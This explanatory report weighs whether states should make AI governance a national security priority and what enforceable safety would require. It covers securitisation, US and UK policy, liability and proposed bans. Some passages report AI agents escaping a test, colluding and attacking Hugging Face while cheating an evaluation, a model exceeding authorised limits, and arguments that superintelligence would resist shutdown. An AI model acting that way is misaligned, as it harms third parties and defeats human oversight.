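# Should states treat AI governance as a national security priority, and what would enforceable safety require?

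## What does it mean to treat AI governance as a national security priority?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines AI governance as the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that govern how people research, develop, deploy and use artificial intelligence. This definition covers both a hospital's rules on chatbots and a treaty on AI between nuclear powers. The dispute over national security is mainly about the rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and for the companies that build them. Governments agreed on roughly that meaning of frontier AI in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union defined frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced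 models of the day. Rules for frontier AI therefore have to be updated as those models improve.

A national security priority is an issue that heads of government and security bodies treat as a threat to the state and put first when they allocate attention, money and legal powers. The term is narrower than "a matter of national security", which politicians apply to a great many things. Defence and counter-terrorism have that rank almost everywhere, and AI now has some signs of it. IBTimes UK reported in *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) that Burnham, the UK prime minister, announced a Cabinet committee on AI in November 2026 and will chair it himself. The Hindustan Times reported in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) that President Donald Trump put his director of national intelligence in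 charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" that answers directly to him and his chief of staff. US funding, however, does not match that rank. The Associated Press, in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), put the budget of CAISI, the US government's centre for testing and standards for frontier AI, at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

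In late September 2026, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now, the new term covers exactly the same technologies, as TechRadar explained in *'Yes, we will make that change'*. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that would exceed human ability in nearly all cognitive work. An American rule on "super intelligence" may therefore apply to ordinary chatbots that a British ban on "superintelligence" would not cover.

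### Promises, orders and statutes

Safety requirements are enforceable if a public authority can check compliance and impose the requirements on developers that refuse. Much of what governments have obtained from AI companies falls short of that, largely because of the kind of policy instrument governments chose.

The easiest instrument to adopt is a voluntary commitment. At the end of September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. According to the Hindustan Times, they agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their tools from hacking into technical systems in unintended ways. The accord gives no official the power to stop a company that later breaks its commitment.

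An executive action is a measure that a government takes under powers it already has, without a new law. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, included provisions for developers to share information about the safety of their models with the government (The Conference Board, *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*). President Donald Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden Era AI Executive Order* treated this as normal, since executive orders tend to be short-lived and each new president decides which ones to keep. An executive action also may not bind anyone while it is in force. Trump's own order of 2 June 2026 set up government vetting of advanced models before their release, but companies may decline to take part. PPC Land's *Trump signs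 AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls this a voluntary copy of the mandatory Biden-era review.

A statute binds people who never agreed to it, and it survives an election unless the new legislature repeals it. The EU's AI Act is the standard example. The European Commission alone enforces the Act's rules for frontier models, as the Institute for Law & AI notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply, as OpenAI did, but those that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Statutes are hard to pass, however. In the United States, a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome the filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House of Representatives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably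 get 60 votes, but that an override would be pretty hard even after the Democrats' large gains in November 2026.

Even a statute cannot be enforced if its key terms are undefined. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticises a proposed American framework whose duties on testing, whistleblowing and liability depend on the phrase "severe risk", which the framework does not define. It cites the precedent of a 2022 law that requires companies to report cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

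Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier AI for the government, by most accounts well, but it is not a regulator. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, concluded that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee AISI access to models before release or disclosure of incidents. It also gives nobody the power to act when a company and the public experts disagree about whether a system is safe. The committee wants a separate regulator. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, that body could demand independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training, block a release and suspend a service already running. These powers are meant for cases where a developer refuses to cooperate.

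### Three claims in one phrase

Calling AI a matter of national security can mean that the country needs protection from AI, that it needs AI to get ahead of its rivals, or that it needs to protect its AI from theft. People who hold one of these views regularly end up praising someone who holds another.

Protection from AI includes protection from its misuse. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recounts that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack planning and biological weapons. On 2 December 2026, three US security bodies issued a joint statement on the risks frontier models pose to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps communications secret. The Paypers reported in *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) that AI developers had recently disclosed discoveries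 that weaken some cryptographic systems now in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat.

The country may also need protection when there is no attacker. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the UK's AI minister, described a run of incidents over the summer at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. In each, people left an AI agent (a system that plans and acts on its own) to work on a task for hours or days, and it took consequential actions that they had not intended. The extreme version of this worry is loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

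Siddharth Yadav, writing for ORF Middle East, distinguishes AI safety, which deals with unintended harm that arises within a system, from AI security, which deals with outsiders who attack or exploit one. An official who associates "national security" only with enemies will prepare for hackers and spies, but may ignore the risk of an AI agent going wrong without any attacker involved.

Seeking advantage through AI is a different goal, and often the more prominent one in Washington. From this perspective, the threat is that American industry will move too slowly. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that in late 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. According to the Associated Press,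 Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top national and economic security priority.

Finally, protecting AI means guarding the models themselves. Novak reported in *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This* that the US Justice Department set up a task force in November 2026 to keep American AI from being compromised, or misused by foreigners and fraudsters. A thief would want a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone with the weights and enough computers can run a copy. Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing them, which would give it fuller access to American models than the US government has.

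Serious writers also combine these claims. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) open *Superintelligence Strategy* with worries about both great-power conflict and rogue actors with capable AI hackers. The Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* argues that the United States should both secure an advantage for democracies and work out what its most dangerous enemies could do with frontier AI. The June 2026 order combines the claims in one list of aims, quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026): harden information systems against external threats, keep adversaries from stealing American intellectual property, and cultivate the country's own AI-enabled capabilities.

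These aims can coexist on paper, but they conflicted over how long that same order would let the government examine a model before its public release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days and the signed version asked for a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Less than two weeks before signing it, Trump had postponed a ceremony out of concern that a similar policy could weaken America's technological edge, according to an agency report in Newsday (2026). Whatever the drafters' reasons, a shorter review gives testers less time to discover that a model can break into a power grid, but it lets a company reach the market sooner and keep more of its lead over Chinese competitors. An official could defend either review period on national security grounds, so making AI a national security priority does not settle how long the review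 should be.

Campaigners for strict limits on AI acknowledge that such limits can reduce national power. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, accept that the international prohibition they want would mean giving up economic and military advantages. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, reject a US-only ban on new data centres, partly because it would weaken the country.

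### How an issue becomes a security issue

Political scientists call the process by which an issue acquires this rank securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book, and *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies it to American AI policy. An actor first presents a danger as an urgent threat to the survival of something people value, and argues that normal procedure is inadequate. Traditionally the thing under threat is the nation state; when it is humanity as a whole, scholars speak of macrosecuritisation. Theorists call the actor's attempt a securitising move, and it succeeds if an audience accepts the claim. Measures that would otherwise seem unacceptable, such as secrecy or action free of the usual constraints, then become legitimate.

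On this account, calling something a security issue is an act, like making a promise or naming a ship. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* takes this comparison from the 1998 book. The theory therefore describes how people treat an issue, not whether the danger exists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells state that a successful securitisation shows only that someone's portrayal of the threat was persuasive. A government can securitise a threat that doesn't exist or give a real one low priority.

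In the autumn of 2026, for example, Trump assigned AI to his intelligence chief because he wanted to secure America's lead, even though he had repeatedly called warnings about the technology a "hoax". Evidence of how dangerous the systems are has to come from elsewhere, such as AISI's tests. According to Narayan, these showed frontier models reliably handling longer and longer cyber tasks. From the end of 2024, the length they could manage doubled every five months, and the newest models did much better than that trend predicted.

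In the original securitisation theory, the audience only gives or refuses its acceptance, according to E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* names the audience as the main element that still needs work. The case of AI supports this, since there are several audiences and they disagree. In September 2026 more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, and his government replied that this was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. At the end of November Burnham told a committee of lawmakers that AI was in danger of speeding beyond human control. He made most of a securitising move but left out the exceptional measures, since those he proposed (human oversight, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment, public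 benefit) are typical of ordinary regulation.

### The theory of change, and where it came from

The call to treat AI governance as a national security priority rests on a theory of change, which is a chain of steps from an action to the result its backers want. First, lawmakers, officials and the public recognise that frontier AI could threaten the state or everyone in it. This recognition spreads across party lines, so the issue outlives a change of government. With that consensus behind them, heads of government make AI a state priority and put money, staff and diplomatic effort into it. This priority gives them the political will to pass binding rules over the companies' objections. The state then enforces the rules on its own developers and, with allies, across borders. ControlAI (2026), a non-profit that briefs lawmakers, has published an unusually explicit version, in which a coalition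 of countries comes to take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war, prohibits it, and enforces the prohibition with inspections and sanctions. People who want much less than a ban can use the same theory, with licences or compulsory tests in place of the prohibition.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), an appeal by researchers, compared AI with other safety-critical technologies. It asked for national institutions with the expertise and authority to enforce standards, and for policies that trigger automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. At the Bletchley summit that November, national security was one concern among several. A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies to test new models against what the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) called "critical national security, safety and societal risks", and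 Britain launched AISI as its contribution. In 2024, companies made further promises around the Seoul summit, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) lists these commitments among the industry's forms of self-governance.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in February, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's statement, and AISI changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security" soon afterwards. Kraus reads the period as a general retreat from AI safety among liberal democracies, driven by Trump but also by industry lobbying and the fear of missing out. Campaigners continued to make their case in terms of security. Between December 2024 and January 2026, ControlAI got more than 110 UK lawmakers to endorse the view that superintelligence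 is a national security threat.

Events moved faster in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Brussels after its launch in April, and the June order followed. The summer's incidents led to the UK minister's statement on 7 September, and the White House accord came at the end of that month. In October Woollacott (2026) reported new British pledges in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*, an article carrying the line that frontier AI is "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power". On 18 November the MPs called for a statute. On 30 November Burnham said that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to seek a "Manchester compact" on AI at the leaders' summit in November 2027. Trump had already posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs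 is a strong and smart president.

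## What is the argument for doing so?

Supporters of treating AI governance as a national security priority rarely set out their whole argument in one place. Put together from what they write, it has five premises:

1. Frontier AI can cause harm on the scale that states treat as a security matter.
2. Companies that compete with each other will not reliably restrain themselves.
3. Only states can compel them.
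4. States use compulsion at the scale needed only for top priorities that have cross-party backing.
5. National security status is how an issue becomes a top priority.

The first three premises, if true, justify compulsory rules of some kind. They don't justify treating AI governance as a national security priority, since a transport ministry can issue compulsory rules too. That further step depends on the last two premises, which have much less evidence behind them.

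### Is the harm large enough?

The best-documented evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), by one of the investigators from outside OpenAI, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Adevărul's *Sute de agenți AI au scăpat de sub control*, relaying Politico, calls it the first known successful cyberattack by an AI model without human instruction. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that the attack went unnoticed for days, until Hugging Face raised the alarm.

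This is strong evidence that agents can escape a test, cooperate and attack an outside company without their developer noticing. It is weaker evidence about scale, because the victim was a single technology firm and the agents were trying to cheat on an evaluation, not to cause damage.

Supporters point to the threat that similar AI systems could pose to infrastructure. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden's, agree in the Foundation for American Innovation's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026) that AI already poses immediate risks to national security. According to Al-Ittihad's Arabic translation of the essay, *الذكاء الاصطناعي والأمن القومي الأميركي*, Anthropic's Mythos and a model from OpenAI had discovered flaws in basic software that people had overlooked for decades, and systems like these could break into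 power grids, hospital computers and banks. Todd Young, a Republican senator, gave much the same warning about hospitals and electric grids, as Gold (2026) reported in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*.

Another argument is that humans could lose control of AI. Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, notes that the head of MI5 worries about future autonomous systems that evade human oversight, and that AISI wrote in December 2025 of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible" loss of control. Irving (2026), AISI's chief scientist until recently, gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance at more than 10% within a decade. These are personal judgments that no one can check. Still, a defence ministry that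 put the chance of nuclear attack at 10% over a decade would be unlikely to wait for a better estimate before acting.

Sceptics reject the extinction claim. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* traces it to science fiction and argues that AI is far more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, since a system that could help design a deadly virus could also help develop the vaccine. That is a fair point about the benefits, but the vaccine could come too late, because a virus spreads on its own while people have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. The article still accepts a good deal of the regulation, calling for independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems.

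Another objection is that existing law is enough. Sam Raus, writing for the conservative site Townhall, argues that fraud, hacking, intellectual property theft and privacy breaches are already illegal. He says governments should enforce those laws when an AI system breaks them and fill any gaps with narrow amendments. In response to the Hugging Face attack, he would give businesses better access to defensive technology.

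Existing law covers plenty of ordinary misuse but fits the Hugging Face case badly. Hacking laws are mostly aimed at people who break in deliberately, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack. Hugging Face could sue for its losses, but only after the damage is done. Waiting until then may be tolerable for a data breach at one company, but not for a regional blackout, which is the kind of harm that leads governments to guard power stations.

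The threat to infrastructure is therefore enough to support the first premise without any claim about extinction, so people who think Irving's 50% estimate is absurd can still accept the premise.

### Will companies restrain themselves?

A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals and barely reduces the danger, because they carry on. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that even worried developers fear slowing down because a competitor or another country could pull ahead. Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos early in 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. CSET, a Georgetown University centre for research on technology and security, warns that companies may also come under pressure to release models that cross their own risk thresholds, because competitors, including Chinese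 ones, may release similar models anyway.

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a policy very close to the second premise. Its safety policy had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the new version dropped that pledge. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

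But the companies did then pause some training. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models again. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what OpenAI had authorised it to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

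AI companies do sometimes restrain themselves. Hunt wrote early in 2026 that he saw no signs that companies could or would pause, but by the end of September two of them had done so without waiting for their rivals. No law required them to pause, and a pause at the frontier is expensive.

But the premise is only that they won't do it *reliably*, and the pauses don't refute that. OpenAI stopped only after its agents had attacked another company. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. Six days after resuming its largest run, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber risk, although the public version refuses advanced requests for help with hacking. Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to decide whether the six days or the refusals were enough.

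Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to have reached a similar view. In an essay that Common Dreams quotes, he wrote that his company had tried to start a "race to the top", in which AI firms would compete on safety. Over the previous few months he had become convinced that this wasn't enough, and he called for a global slowdown.

Competition is only part of the problem. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, argues that companies lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage these risks. It predicts that voluntary information sharing with the government won't be enough as companies have more to lose from being open. The Hoover Institution paper makes the same point about working out how an enemy might build and use a dangerous model. That work is unlikely to be profitable, and it needs classified intelligence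 that companies don't have. Even a well-meaning company with no rivals would probably do too little of it.

### Could anyone else compel them?

Liability is the most serious alternative to regulation. If an AI company had to pay for the harm its models cause, it would have a reason to prevent that harm, and officials would not need to write detailed safety rules. The Hoover Institution paper describes how this could work. Courts usually weigh a product's risks against its usefulness and ask whether the producer took reasonable precautions, relying on expert analysis to decide what was reasonable. If a public body such as AISI published findings that a model's catastrophic risks clearly outweighed its benefits, any company that made such a model would face claims large enough to bankrupt it.

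Relying on lawsuits to make AI companies careful has several problems. The same paper predicts a period of uncertainty in which courts in different places reach different answers, partly because even the makers of AI products often can't explain how they work. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, warns that legal protections written for makers of traditional military equipment can also shield AI companies when their models fail. The most basic problem is that a company can't pay out more than it owns. Once the possible damage exceeds the company's value, the threat of being sued gives its shareholders no further reason to avoid a larger disaster, and the worst disasters would leave no court to hear the case.

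Insurance has the same limit. Another is that insurers usually price a risk from past losses, and there are very few for frontier AI. Insurers could refuse to cover a reckless developer, but the developer could carry on without cover unless a law made insurance compulsory.

Market pressure works better on defects that customers notice. A business will drop a chatbot that leaks its data, but it has less reason to drop one that serves it well and mostly endangers other people. Amodei's "race to the top" was an attempt to make the market reward safety, and he is now asking for something stronger.

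Liability is also a form of state power, since it depends on courts that can seize a company's money. The claim that only states can compel is therefore true almost by definition. The disagreement is over whether the state should act before or after harm occurs, and the case for acting before gets stronger as the harm gets larger and harder to reverse.

States can get AI models taken offline. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. It is hard to think of an insurer or a group of customers that could have done the same. Britain is in a weaker position because its AISI depends on the companies' consent.

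A government with the power to compel an AI company may still not know what to require of it. According to the Hoover paper, governments have no prospect of matching the money, staff and knowledge of private firms. The 2026 American framework would partly address this by placing a dedicated team of examiners inside each leading AI company, modelled on the federal examiners who oversee large banks and nuclear plants. The team would have full access to the company's models and facilities, and would check safeguards while the company was still building a model.

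### Does compulsion need top priority and both parties?

Supporters mostly assert this premise, and the direct evidence for it is thin. Ball and Buchanan come closest to offering some. They write that both parties in Washington agree that the government should act on AI, yet, in Al-Ittihad's translation, Congress had passed no law to manage AI's risks. CAISI, the government's testing centre, had gone a long time without a director and was short of experts. If that's accurate, agreement between the parties was not enough and urgency was missing, but lobbying or a crowded legislative calendar would also explain these facts.

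There is also a lot of evidence against this argument. Governments force carmakers, airlines, railways and drug companies to meet strict safety standards, and have not needed to treat the risks as a national security priority to do so. The Persuasion article lists many such cases and concludes that the best approach combines clear government standards with procedures that keep costs to business low. The EU's AI Act is based largely on product safety and fundamental rights.

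Supporters can reply that AI differs from cars. Much of the older regulation took decades to develop and followed fatal accidents, but CNAS argues that waiting for threats to materialise would be inadequate for many AI risks because effective safeguards take time to build. Governments also believe that the first country to develop better AI would gain something like dominance over the others, which they mostly didn't believe about cars. A safety rule for AI therefore has to overcome the fear of losing a race as well as the usual complaints about cost.

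This reply works, but it leaves a narrower premise than the original. The more a rule demands, the more priority it needs. CSET lists measures that American agencies could mostly take with their existing powers and budgets, such as sharing intelligence about cyber threats with AI companies and drawing up best practices. Compulsory audits would need fairly ordinary legislation. A worldwide ban with inspections and sanctions would need years of sustained attention from several heads of government, so the fourth premise looks plausible for such a ban.

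The need for cross-party backing also varies by country. A bill in the US Senate usually needs it, because one party rarely has 60 votes. A British government with a majority can pass a law without opposition votes, but the next government will probably keep the law if it had cross-party support. The June shutdown complicates the claim that cross-party backing is necessary, because the American executive acted without a new statute from Congress. It also shows why people want a statute. An executive that acts alone can reverse its decision as quickly as it made it, and Rasser, judging by his title, thinks the United States lacks options between doing nothing and shutting AI down.

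### Is national security the way to get there?

The case for the last premise is that both parties already take security seriously, and it already has institutions and funding. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* relies on this when it proposes that the US government treat AI as it already treats nuclear material, dangerous pathogens and weapons systems. Government agencies would set hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear sites and biological laboratories, and each level would have its own compulsory safeguards. Lawmakers who accept controls on plutonium could accept these on the same principles.

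Treating AI as a national security priority can also change which level of government controls it. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress, not the individual American states, must control a technology so central to national security and foreign relations.

AI governance can reach the top of the agenda in other ways, though, and one of them was quite effective in 2026. Coxon's resignation post got 153 million views in a day and a half, and three days after his warning, more than 70 British MPs and peers appealed to Burnham. They seem to have been moved, at least on that occasion, by an insider saying publicly that his colleagues thought their work might kill everyone. The best-known cross-party appeal, signed by Steve Bannon, once an adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, doesn't mention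 states or their security either. The statement, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, asks for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely, along with strong public support.

A more damaging objection is that the national security label can weaken safety standards, the opposite of what safety campaigners want, even as it brings AI real priority and funding. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that this has already happened. It says that people in the AI industry compare the technology to nuclear weapons, but use talk of an arms race and speculative existential risks to discard the strict safety thresholds established in the nuclear age. They justify this by claiming that rapid adoption of AI proves American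 superiority over China.

Supporters can answer that the fault lies in the policies governments adopt under the national security label. If the label came with the hazard levels and examiners of the 2026 framework, it would bring nuclear-style safety standards as well as nuclear-style rhetoric. That is possible, but the label doesn't guarantee it, and campaigners who succeed in making AI a security issue don't get to write the policy that follows. The nuclear precedent should also temper hopes of quick results. Few issues have ever ranked higher than nuclear weapons, yet according to the Hoover Institution paper, the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first agreement, a partial ban on nuclear tests.

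The fifth premise is therefore too strong. National security status may be the quickest way for an issue to reach heads of government, but it isn't the only way for an issue to become a priority, and it brings risks that ordinary safety regulation doesn't.

### A ban, a lead or a threat

People who accept most of these premises still want very different things from the state, because they put their weight on different ones.

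In The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Labour MP Alex Sobel argues that nobody could control a superintelligent system built with anything like today's methods. He says it would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. He calls it "a threat actor in its own right", as dangerous to the country that built it as to any other. Sobel had already proposed a power to switch off dangerous AI, but he concedes that this has limits against a system more capable than the engineers in charge of it. His bill, introduced in September 2026, would prohibit developing superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek an international agreement. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes similar efforts in the United States.

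In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti rejects the slowdown that the company heads have proposed, because delaying superintelligence would not change what happens when it arrives. He would ban only superintelligence and allow other AI development, including for defence. He wants strong countries to form a coalition, ban superintelligence at home and stop anyone else from building it. They would start with agreements between pairs of countries, backed by deterrence and by the West's hold over the supply of advanced chips. He doesn't want a global regulator.

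The case for a ban depends most on an extreme version of the first premise. Attacks on power grids would justify testing and licensing, but prohibiting a whole class of systems everywhere is justified only if nobody could control superintelligence. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, recognises this in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He says that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, whereas a superintelligent system would be an agent, and that scientists have no technical means in sight to control it. He infers that no state has an interest in one being built. That inference would fail if a state believed it could control such a system, because it would then expect an enormous military advantage. Hunt, who also wants a moratorium, admits that the major military powers have a clear incentive to pursue superintelligence. Raus doubts that China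 would respect a ban, and adds that there is no legal or scientific definition of what would be banned. Miotti answers the doubt about China by pointing to chips and deterrence, but the missing definition is a harder problem for a law that is supposed to be enforceable.

Ball and Buchanan want the United States to stay ahead in AI and manage the risks as it goes. The essay in Al-Ittihad puts US production of computing power at nearly a hundred times China's. They would protect that advantage by tightening export controls on chips and the machines that make them, and by cracking down on smuggling. They want Congress to require independent bodies, under government supervision, to audit what AI companies claim and do about safety. They also want talks with China about dangers to everyone, such as terrorists with biological weapons designed with AI. None of this requires superintelligence to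 be uncontrollable, or even close. But Congress would have to act, so their argument depends most on the fourth premise, about priority and cross-party support. If ordinary politics could deliver audits and export controls, their appeal for unity would be unnecessary.

The Hoover Institution paper also argues for seeking a lead in AI, in this case for a coalition of democracies. It recommends that governments prepare for loss of control as well as for hostile states, and takes no position on how soon AI will match humans in all areas. The paper hardly relies on the claim that only states can compel companies. It recommends starting with voluntary guidance, turning that into technical standards over time, and keeping the new security partnership separate from the industry's regulators. Its argument depends instead on the second premise, since companies left to themselves would do too little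 to study how enemies might use AI. The paper also predicts that governments will depend on AI companies for defence, and concludes that the public has a compelling interest in those companies' ability to innovate and grow. This reasoning supports both treating AI as a security matter and being lenient with the companies that build it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their version of the argument on deterrence. They want frontier AI treated as an urgent national security priority, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*. Their model is nuclear deterrence, with each power held back by what its rivals would do to a project that threatened them. This version depends most on the fifth premise, because the threat is credible only if security services and heads of government regard a foreign AI project roughly as they would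 a missile programme. It depends much less on whether companies restrain themselves or a bill can get 60 votes, because the pressure comes from outside the country.

The camps overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, co-wrote both the Hoover paper and the one on deterrence. Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, as reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He urged the industry to leave its "default path" but still thought it could build a technology that gives people more control over their lives.

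## How does a national security label change the way AI is regulated?

Treating AI as a national security priority tends to change who regulates it, which legal powers they use, which risks they consider, and how much risk they accept. It also tends to change which uses are exempt from the rules and how much the public and the courts can see, although the designation does not change any law by itself.

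### Who decides

A product regulator usually works at some distance from ministers, under a statute that defines its powers, whereas responsibility for security issues tends to move towards the head of government. In July 2026 the UK government transferred AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and created an AI taskforce with a prime ministerial adviser, according to its *Machinery of Government changes*.

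Being close to the prime minister can bring safety officials attention and money. In October the government announced another £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

AISI loses some independence by sitting in the Cabinet Office, which also leads the adoption of AI across the civil service and so has its own reasons to want AI used quickly. AISI would find it harder than a regulator with a separate statute to publish a finding that embarrassed the prime minister. A security remit also doesn't guarantee a place near the top of government. In the same reorganisation, the unit that screens foreign investment for security risks moved from the Cabinet Office to the business department.

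### Powers built for other purposes

Security law appeals to anyone who wants quick action because much of it already exists. ORF Middle East points out that safety rules can take years of consultation, as the EU's AI Act did, whereas governments can pursue AI security in the short term by enforcing existing cybersecurity and data protection rules. The United States also has stronger tools, including export controls, procurement bans and emergency production powers.

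Export controls restrict which foreigners may receive a technology. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the US Commerce Department can require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad or share it with a foreign national inside the country. The department's use of this power led to the shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, and that the company suspended access for all customers to avoid problems in complying.

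That was fast, since one of the models had been on the market for three days. But an export control restricts access by nationality, and a model that helps people build weapons is just as dangerous when the user is American. Americans lost access only because Anthropic found it impractical to separate them from other users.

Procurement bans stop government bodies, and sometimes their contractors, from using a company's products. They can cost a company a lot of money without any finding that it broke a law. They have little effect on a developer that doesn't want government business, and officials can use them against cautious developers as well as reckless ones. The Pentagon, for example, labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute about using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

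The main emergency production law is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress renews for limited periods. It allows a president to prioritize government orders, direct scarce materials and demand information from industry. Biden's 2023 executive order used the last of these powers to make developers report large training runs and safety test results, which is about as close as security law has come to ordinary safety regulation. However, Congress wrote the Act to secure production, and it contains no standard for a safe model. A president could try to use it to make a company supply a model that the company considers unsafe.

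These powers are more useful for pressuring a developer than for checking what it has done. None of them includes a test of whether a model is safe, so officials must get one from elsewhere, such as AISI or CAISI, or act without one.

### Does harm need an attacker?

Safety usually means preventing harm from any cause, while security means preventing harm from an adversary. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) gives aviation and nuclear engineering as examples of safety, where equipment can fail by accident, and airport checks as an example of security, where someone may attack. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both.

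On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the risks behind the new name as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties to defence scientists. Kyle nevertheless said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair said it had focused on security from the start.

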